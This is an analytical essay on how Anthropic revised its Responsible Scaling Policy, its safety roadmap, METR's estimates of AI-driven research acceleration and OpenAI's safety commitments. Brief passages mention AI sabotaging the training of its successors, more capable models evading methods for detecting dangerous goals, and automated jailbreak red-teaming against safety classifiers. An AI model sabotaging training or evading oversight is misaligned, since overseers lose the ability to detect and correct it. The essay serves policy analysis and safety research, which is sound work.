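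Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, even in the middle of training. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective computing power below the danger threshold. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow only fourfold before the next test, so it would still be below the danger threshold by a factor of 1.5. If a test triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test turned out to be too cautious. Otherwise it had to wait for the safeguards, and if the model had already passed the danger threshold, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

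Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

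This version presents a short timeline as a reason to work hard. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant "in the next year or two", which was a good forecast. The requirements were achievable, and to meet them Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite, believes that its models would not have become so hard to misuse without something like the policy.

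### How Anthropic loosened the policy before 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, about when it was falling due, and activated ASL-3 less than two months later. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. The same update added some higher thresholds, which partly fulfilled the promise. But Anthropic did not settle the matching safeguards, and in 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

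Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin when it lengthened the testing interval in October 2024. It acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It kept the fourfold rule, which is useful if timelines are short because it requires testing sooner when progress is faster. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit triggers the test first. At double that pace, the fourfold increase takes less than four months and triggers the test before the six-month limit. Anthropic removed this rule in Version 3.0. It must still publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it decides which models qualify.

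Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, shortly before ASL-3 came into force. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that ASL-3 was mainly about large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but Karnofsky's explanation is partly about time. Some people at the company had thought it was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time it turned out to have. A short timeline may therefore have affected what Anthropic counted as ASL-3 security, although the company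 didn't give this as an official reason.

The change that most prepared the way for version 3.0 was in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the footnote's exception for emergencies grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The commitment to pause had therefore depended on rivals' actions for sixteen months before Anthropic openly dropped it. Few readers would have guessed this from the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

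### What changed in version 3.0

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. At each of four thresholds, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its AI will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation at two of the thresholds. The first is AI that helps people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better for such AI. The second is AI with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, such as by tampering with how its successors are trained. For this threshold, Anthropic will report on its models' abilities and how it monitors them.

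Anthropic makes no such prediction for the two more dangerous thresholds, AI that helps create new weapons worse than past pandemics and AI that automates research. For both, the industry's standard would probably include security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. For automated research, it would also protect against malicious insiders, even the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is less definite. It consists of ambitious security research, fuller records of its AI development, and other goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic will not guarantee that it can keep AI this advanced safe by itself.

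Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It did weaken its promise of stronger protection later. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match it. The new policy sets a lower standard that Anthropic has to raise only if rivals have strong safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the old policy would still require Anthropic to pause, while the new one does not require it to delay. This will often be the situation, because AI companies keep much of their work secret.

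### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios, which were the same in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

- **Anthropic leads.** It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
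- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** There is strong evidence that all of those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument themselves. Anthropic must delay until it matches them.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do as well, but it need not delay.

A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model could therefore help design a new biological weapon without triggering any delay under Appendix A, as long as it could not also transform AI research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, so the first half of the "Anthropic leads" condition is probably now true, and whether the company must delay depends on its rivals.

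How often could Anthropic be sure that no rival was close? The simple model from the first section gives a rough idea. Suppose there are n rivals, each equally likely to reach the capability in any month, with a median wait of m months. If they progress independently, the chance that none of them gets there within s months is

2^(−ns/m)

With three rivals, the results are:

| Median wait for each rival | None within 3 months | None within 6 months | None within 12 months |
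|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 24 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 84 months | 93% | 86% | 74% |

Anthropic does not define "clear evidence" or "soon". If the terms mean 90% confidence that no rival will get there within six months, the median time for each rival to get there would have to be almost ten years. A company whose leaders expect powerful AI within two years could hardly believe that about competitors who use similar chips and methods.

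The real odds may be better than this, because rivals do not progress independently. If all three would reach the capability at the same time, they would count as one rival, and with a 24-month median the chance of six months without a rival reaching it would be 84%. Anthropic may also learn that its competitors are struggling. If automated research speeds up Anthropic's progress before its rivals', its lead could grow just as the rule begins to apply. But Anthropic would still have to know about models that other companies use only internally, and it admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

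Even when the rule applies, Anthropic must delay only while its lead is significant. If it is nine months ahead and considers a lead of under three months insignificant, it must wait at most six months. After that it can proceed, even if its safeguards are unfinished.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the appendix's largest gap in the second of two reviews titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the appendix omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. None of the three scenarios requires a delay in that case, and Mowshowitz assumes that Anthropic would go ahead. One careless competitor near the front is enough to produce this case, so the "every competitor is careful" rule becomes less likely to apply as more companies catch up. Karnofsky also expects little from these commitments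 and regards them mainly as a statement of intentions.

### Why a short timeline makes a lone pause costlier

Anthropic's main argument for rewriting the policy is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. When it published this argument, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was forecasting how rivals would behave, not when powerful AI would arrive.

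On the day of the release, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of AI crossing the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers once AI crossed them. He saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing it so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

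He argues, in effect, that the promised pause lasts from when the AI could be built until the safeguard it needs is ready. If security against state attackers takes five years to build, a company that expects the AI in two years has promised to pause for three, while one that expects it in seven would not need to pause.

A paused company also falls behind faster when progress is fast. With ninefold annual growth in effective scale, the baseline in Anthropic's example, a company that stands still for six months falls behind by a factor of three. If AI research doubles the pace for everyone, it falls behind by a factor of nine in the same period. A short timeline can therefore make the pause longer and mean that the company loses more ground each month.

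The same short timeline can also be used to argue for a pause, because it makes the danger more urgent and a company with unfinished safeguards has the strongest reason to stop. Williams and Freund argue that pausing alone would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate. Because tests cannot clearly show that a model is dangerous, he thinks a company that stopped would look alarmist and its competitors would benefit. He also thinks people take a call for a truce more seriously when it comes from the company in the lead.

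Neither side has direct evidence, since no leading company has ever paused for years. Karnofsky's prediction seems plausible for a pause based on ambiguous tests, but less so for a pause after a serious accident. He accepts that a company could be right to stop on its own in some circumstances, but he objects to promising it in advance.

Karnofsky also thought the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If its staff declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company might have to pause, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think their decisions were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure himself. Short timelines increase the pressure, since the decisions come sooner and a pause would last longer.

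### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In the first of his two reviews, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it did. People had relied on the commitment when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or trust it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Habryka, some of them said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

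Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to revise the policy with the board's approval, and Anthropic followed a similar procedure in 2026. This is the usual defence of the 2026 rewrite. But Anthropic had also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and it envisaged a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. The rewrite was not incremental, since it removed the central commitment, and the reason for it was ordinary commercial competition, not an emergency. Anthropic's right to revise the policy made the change legitimate, but the change still went against expectations that the company had encouraged.

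Before the rewrite, a review on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum page about the 2023 announcement, had already argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic's presentation of it had been misleading. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear, later said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

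Drake Thomas, another employee, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, prefers the new policy. But he says that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault. He adds that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Version 2.1, released two months later, still described the policy as a public commitment. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. Still, for about a year many employees had better reason than the public to doubt that the promise would last.

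On this evidence, Anthropic did not violate the policy by replacing it, but it went back on a commitment it had encouraged people to rely on. Few of its critics wanted it to keep the old text regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the original unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he believed the company should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to use it.

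Williams and Freund moved further towards approval. Their first reaction was rather negative, partly because the pause commitment had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also came to see Anthropic's new public risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally, as a real gain. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

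Five weeks after the rewrite, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. This indicates Anthropic's intentions but adds no obligation, since any company may stop work when it likes. Mowshowitz's more practical concern is that Anthropic no longer promises to keep itself able to pause, whereas in 2023 it committed to planning its finances for a pause. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. The closest it has come is a six-week delay to its latest model in November 2026. It might extend the delay in January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

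### How much of the change was due to short timelines?

Anthropic put the most weight on competition among its official reasons for the rewrite. It did not cite a date for powerful AI, although the roadmap published alongside the policy anticipated automated research as early as the start of 2027. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in comments quoted by Mowshowitz, that "with the rapid advance of AI" it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

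Karnofsky's account is the best evidence that timelines mattered, because he led the work and names a two-year horizon. The timing is also consistent with this. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed the next threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed that requirement. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for a new policy a year earlier, so this model can't have been the original reason.

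A short timeline also can't explain the change by itself, because Anthropic already had one when it made the promise in 2023. The difference was that ASL-3 was hard but possible to build within two years, while security against the most capable states was not. Several of Karnofsky's objections would apply on any timeline. He thinks it is very difficult to write good thresholds years in advance, and that a policy should not punish a company for admitting that its models are dangerous.

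If Anthropic's leaders had expected AI to reach the higher thresholds in ten years rather than two, they would probably still have replaced the fixed safety levels with something more flexible. But they would have had much less reason to give up the commitment to pause, because they would have had time to build the security and persuade governments to require it of everyone.

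## Were Anthropic's safeguards due before the AI it forecast?

Most of Anthropic's safeguards were due before the AI it forecast, but the largest security goal was not. Anthropic published the forecast and a list of dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, alongside version 3.0 of its policy. The company thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Most of the original goals were due by January 1, 2027, but the largest security goal, a broad upgrade of the company's security, was due July 1, 2027.

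On November 10, 2026, before either date, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for automated AI research because of the progress it expected from future models. Five of its goals were still open.

### What became of each goal

The table shows the goals as of the roadmap's October 19 update. The finished and changed goals come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive, which gives their original wording and dates.

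| Goal | Set in 2026 | Original date | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | February | Apr 1, 2026 | None | Two under way by Apr 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | February | Apr 1, 2026 | None | Finished Mar 29; no follow-up goal |
| Proposals for policymakers | February | July 1, 2026 | None | Counted as met on July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | February | Oct 1, 2026 | One rule reworded July 10 | Retired Oct 19, partly done |
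| Automated red-teaming | February | Jan 1, 2027 | None | Done Oct 6, 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | February | Jan 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | February | Jan 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Broad security upgrade | February | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added Oct 19 | Open |
| Isolated-network study, first phase | April | May 15, 2026 | Moved to Sept 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
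| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | April | Sept 30, 2026 | Renamed | Done |
| Proposal on outside evaluators inside AI companies | October | Dec 15, 2026 | None | Open |
| Policy options for the pace of AI development | October | Jan 15, 2027 | None | Open |

The first two goals, choosing some projects and writing a report, were easy. Anthropic was highly confident that it could meet them, and it did so more or less on time. It then decided against a dated follow-up goal on data retention because it thought its internal processes would keep the work going. The work may well have continued, but outsiders no longer have a deadline to hold Anthropic to.

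Automated red-teaming was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways to get a model past its safeguards, and it wanted an internal system that could match all of them combined. It built an automated one and tested it on eight questions from its earlier contests, against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

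By its own assessment, Anthropic met this goal nearly three months early, though it has yet to publish the details. In the first section's simple model, the arrival of AI and the completion of a safeguard were independent. Here, though, better AI made a safety task much faster. If that happened with most safeguards, short timelines would threaten them less, but few of the other goals are as easy to automate as a search for jailbreaks, which has a clear measure of success.

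The Constitution goal went less well. Claude's Constitution describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have. The company planned to check a sample of its training data against the document, use interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) in its alignment assessments, and thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are safe. Interpretability became an important part of the assessments. Anthropic found nothing in the training data check that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. The company tested its safety arguments on models it had deliberately made misaligned, but less extensively than it had intended.

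Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable. The shortfall in testing is more worrying, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February warned that the company's methods for detecting dangerous goals were designed with current models in mind, and that more capable models might be better at evading them. Alignment, one of the roadmap's four areas, has had no goal with a deadline since October 19. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful. It will still update the public Constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a newer version.

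### A safeguard slower than the forecast

An isolated network has no ordinary connection to the outside world, which makes it much harder for hackers to steal a model's weights or tamper with its training. Isolation also slows everyday research. In April 2026 Anthropic set out to learn how its main work would run on such a network. By May 15 it would list the components it needed and make a first estimate of the cost and time.

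On May 5 Anthropic moved that date to September 30 and gave priority to the broad security upgrade, which it expected to do more for safety. After early discussions, it was also "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it said powerful AI might be developed. Anthropic was thus publicly acknowledging that this safeguard would probably take longer to put in place than powerful AI would take to arrive. Karnofsky had made the same argument about security against state-backed hackers when he defended the February rewrite.

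Given that belief, the change of priorities made sense, because a company with perhaps two years left gains more from finishing many ordinary protections than from half-building an ambitious one. But Anthropic had started its ambitious projects because it might one day face the world's best-resourced attackers. Those attackers would have the strongest motive to steal AI that could automate research, and the short timeline led Anthropic to put off work on a defence against them.

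By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and had looked at the parts that would take longest to change. It spent most of the effort measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. Anthropic gave little attention to the physical security controls named in the original goal, and it considered the goal "broadly" achieved. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. That is more than one would have expected from its doubts in May, though an AI company would have to isolate other work too.

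Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of the long list of improvements in its broad security upgrade by July 1, 2027. It did not include this upgrade among its examples of what it expected to finish before AI could automate research, so it never promised to have the upgrade ready in time. If that AI arrived in the first quarter of 2027, the upgrade would be at least three months late by Anthropic's own dates.

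How much those months matter depends on how likely "plausible" means, and Anthropic gave no probability. The simple model from the first section gives a rough answer. If, in February 2026, the AI had a 25% chance of arriving by the end of March 2027, it had about a 30% chance of arriving before the upgrade was due in July 2027. With a deadline of January 1, 2027, the chance of it arriving before the upgrade was due would have been about 20%. The earlier deadline would have removed about a third of the risk. Most of the remaining risk is that the AI arrives in 2026, before almost any realistic date for the upgrade.

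### What a doubling means

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research by seeing or expecting AI progress at double the earlier pace, even if no model could replace its staff. Under the February policy, AI met the standard for doubling if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this refers to how quickly AI capabilities improve, not to each researcher's output.

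The clarification makes a large difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

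Even if Kwa is right, AI progress need not have doubled, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to

√(research output × computing power)

If research output doubles and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. Research output would have to quadruple for the pace to double. Someone could have read the February wording to mean that doubling productivity was enough to cross the threshold. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading, which would have made the threshold easier to reach.

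*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the July version, which is still in force, describes the baseline in two ways. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, since a company could also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress. This condition concerns the feedback loop Amodei described at Davos and separates a one-off improvement from the start of recursive self-improvement.

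### The evidence up to September 2026

In February Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It judged that its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from being able to do all the work of AI research. But its tests could no longer show this clearly. Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher if it scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

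The company therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought that, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

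METR published a critical review in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out its objections to the survey in detail:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which covered every chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.
- Five of the sixteen had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, and not with the others. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model.
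- One of the five never directly answered the question, so it was inaccurate to say that no participant thought the model met the threshold.
- The key question stood in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing, along with the survey's title and opening, nudged staff towards understating what the model could do.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. This included METR's own tests and the fact that the model had been in public use for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It also disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which makes its criticism more credible, though a veto could discourage criticism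 in other cases.

METR's most far-sighted objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could accelerate massively even though the staff kept their jobs. Six months later Anthropic met its threshold for the speed of progress, but said its newest model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

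The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the revised threshold. In the public version, quoted by Zinner, the company said its earliest signs of acceleration amounted to less than a doubling in speed. It was fairly sure that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had since done much to keep progress fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to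 tell 1.97 from 2. The public wording was literally accurate, but readers would have taken it to mean that the acceleration was well below the threshold.

According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the August report covers. METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

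Anthropic kept to its position in September. On September 1, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

### What METR found inside the company

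METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

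METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, gained about 15 points a year up to October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that. This is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

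Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

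METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. If the 80% is roughly right, automation easily accounts for the "substantial part" of the speed-up that the policy requires. It is harder to say whether the speed-up amounts to a doubling in the policy's sense, because METR used a different baseline.

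METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, while the February policy's was 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's period, a pace double METR's baseline would be more than double the policy's. The same applies to the July wording if AI was already helping researchers somewhat in 2025. For example, if that help had made progress 20% faster, 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 2.3 times the pace without AI.

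But Anthropic must also compare its rate of progress with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI, which could make the threshold harder to reach. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. If Anthropic counts that period as progress without much help from AI, it would have to double a higher rate. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and models may be improving more slowly at choosing research questions or judging results. So the estimate is good evidence that Anthropic was near the threshold in October, but it does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

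Outsiders can't examine the matter much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. According to the Korean summary, METR had also planned, under its agreement with Anthropic, to verify how the company divides its computing power, but Anthropic removed this from the scope partway through. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than it would like.

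Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere, and it fits the company's short timeline. If rivals learned how to automate research, dangerous AI could arrive sooner. But this risk also gives a company reason to withhold more evidence as it nears the threshold, when the public most needs to check its claims.

### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic disclosed its change of view in its prospectus, the document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In the first version, which Zinner compared with the later ones, the company warned on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it amended the prospectus to add that it had failed to notice one in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same amendment reported its third-quarter results, according to Rijo (2026),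 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR had examined an early version in September, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

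The next day Anthropic filed a second amendment, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted the earlier filing's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner points out that the two documents can both be right, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), he headed his discussion of the card's section on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Customers could learn from the card that the new model was below the threshold, but they had to read a financial filing to learn that the company was not. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom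 or on its policy page.

The November filing also does not contradict Anthropic's September statement, because the filing was about what the company expected and the earlier statement was about what it had measured. The policy counts either measurements or expectations. This is sensible because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for proof loses time it could have spent on safeguards. METR calls this an early warning threshold, and by that standard it worked as it should.

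Whether the safeguards were due depends largely on how far ahead Anthropic looks when it says "expect". Since February, Anthropic has said in its roadmap that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate research by early 2027. That is weaker than saying it expects this to happen, but if the company fully believed its own short timeline, it could have declared the threshold met months earlier. The November filing does not name the future models, specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or give a date. Zinner notes that the redactions prevented METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic expects the doubling next month or next year.

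### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, unless one of the conditions for delay in Appendix A also applies. It also does not require the company to reach the security standard it recommends to the whole industry, or to finish the roadmap by any date.

Anthropic's firmest obligation is to report. It wrote in February that it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its models could not automate research. Under the policy, these reports should describe the company's progress on safety and go to outside reviewers. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow.

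The policy's plans for this threshold largely match the roadmap. They include what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record all its critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.

The monitoring matters most for this kind of acceleration. As Claude does more of the research, people will see less of it directly, and Anthropic warns in its filing that some processes may become difficult for any group of humans to understand and control. Model theft is dangerous at any speed of research, but poor records become more dangerous when research is fast, because a flaw in one model can affect several successors before anyone finds it.

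### The goals still open on November 10

Anthropic's proposal on outside evaluators was due 35 days after the filing. The monitoring of internal development and the automated investigation of attacks were due in 52 days, the options for controlling the pace of AI in 66 days, and the broad security upgrade in 233 days, or almost eight months. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates, its models will improve as much before the upgrade is due as they previously did in fifteen months.

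Whether the safeguards are late depends on when the acceleration happens. If it comes in spring 2027, the monitoring system could be in place first, provided Anthropic meets its January date. Only the security upgrade would be late, and it would be partly complete. If the doubling had already happened by July 2026, which METR thinks is plausible, the first months of faster research passed before either safeguard was due.

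Anthropic has also met only some of the goals it expected to finish before AI could automate research. It has completed the two ambitious security projects, the proposals for policymakers, and the automated red-teaming. The goals for monitoring and attack investigations remain open. Anthropic still lists consistent alignment audits among its expectations, but it has retired the goal that would have set a date for them.

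In October Anthropic added a goal about the pace of AI development. It now believes governments may need to control that pace directly, because automated research could move faster than laws or safety measures. It has promised to publish a proposal by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to.

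## Do OpenAI's safety commitments fit its dates for automated research?

OpenAI's commitments fit the first of its two dates for automated research, but not yet the second. In September 2026 the company announced it had built its AI research intern on schedule, and it already had most of the protections its safety framework requires for AI near that level. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching that goal could take it past a threshold at which it has promised to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. The framework doesn't specify them, and OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely.

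OpenAI has based safety promises on short timelines before. In 2018 it promised to help a rival if one came close to AGI, but it left that promise out of the principles it published in 2026. In 2023 it started a four-year project on controlling superintelligence, which ended within a year.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI included a clause in its Charter about assisting a safety-conscious rival because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The typical trigger for assisting is a better-than-even chance that the rival will build AGI within two years. In the simple model from the first section, a rival meets that condition once its median wait for AGI falls below 24 months.

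Anthropic met the condition in March 2025, judging by the forecast it gave the US government. Google DeepMind is close to meeting it. Legg gives even odds by 2028, which is now about two years away at most, though Hassabis's "two to three years" is still slightly too long. But a rival's own forecast is a poor trigger, since Musk's April 2024 forecast would also have met the condition and turned out to be wrong.

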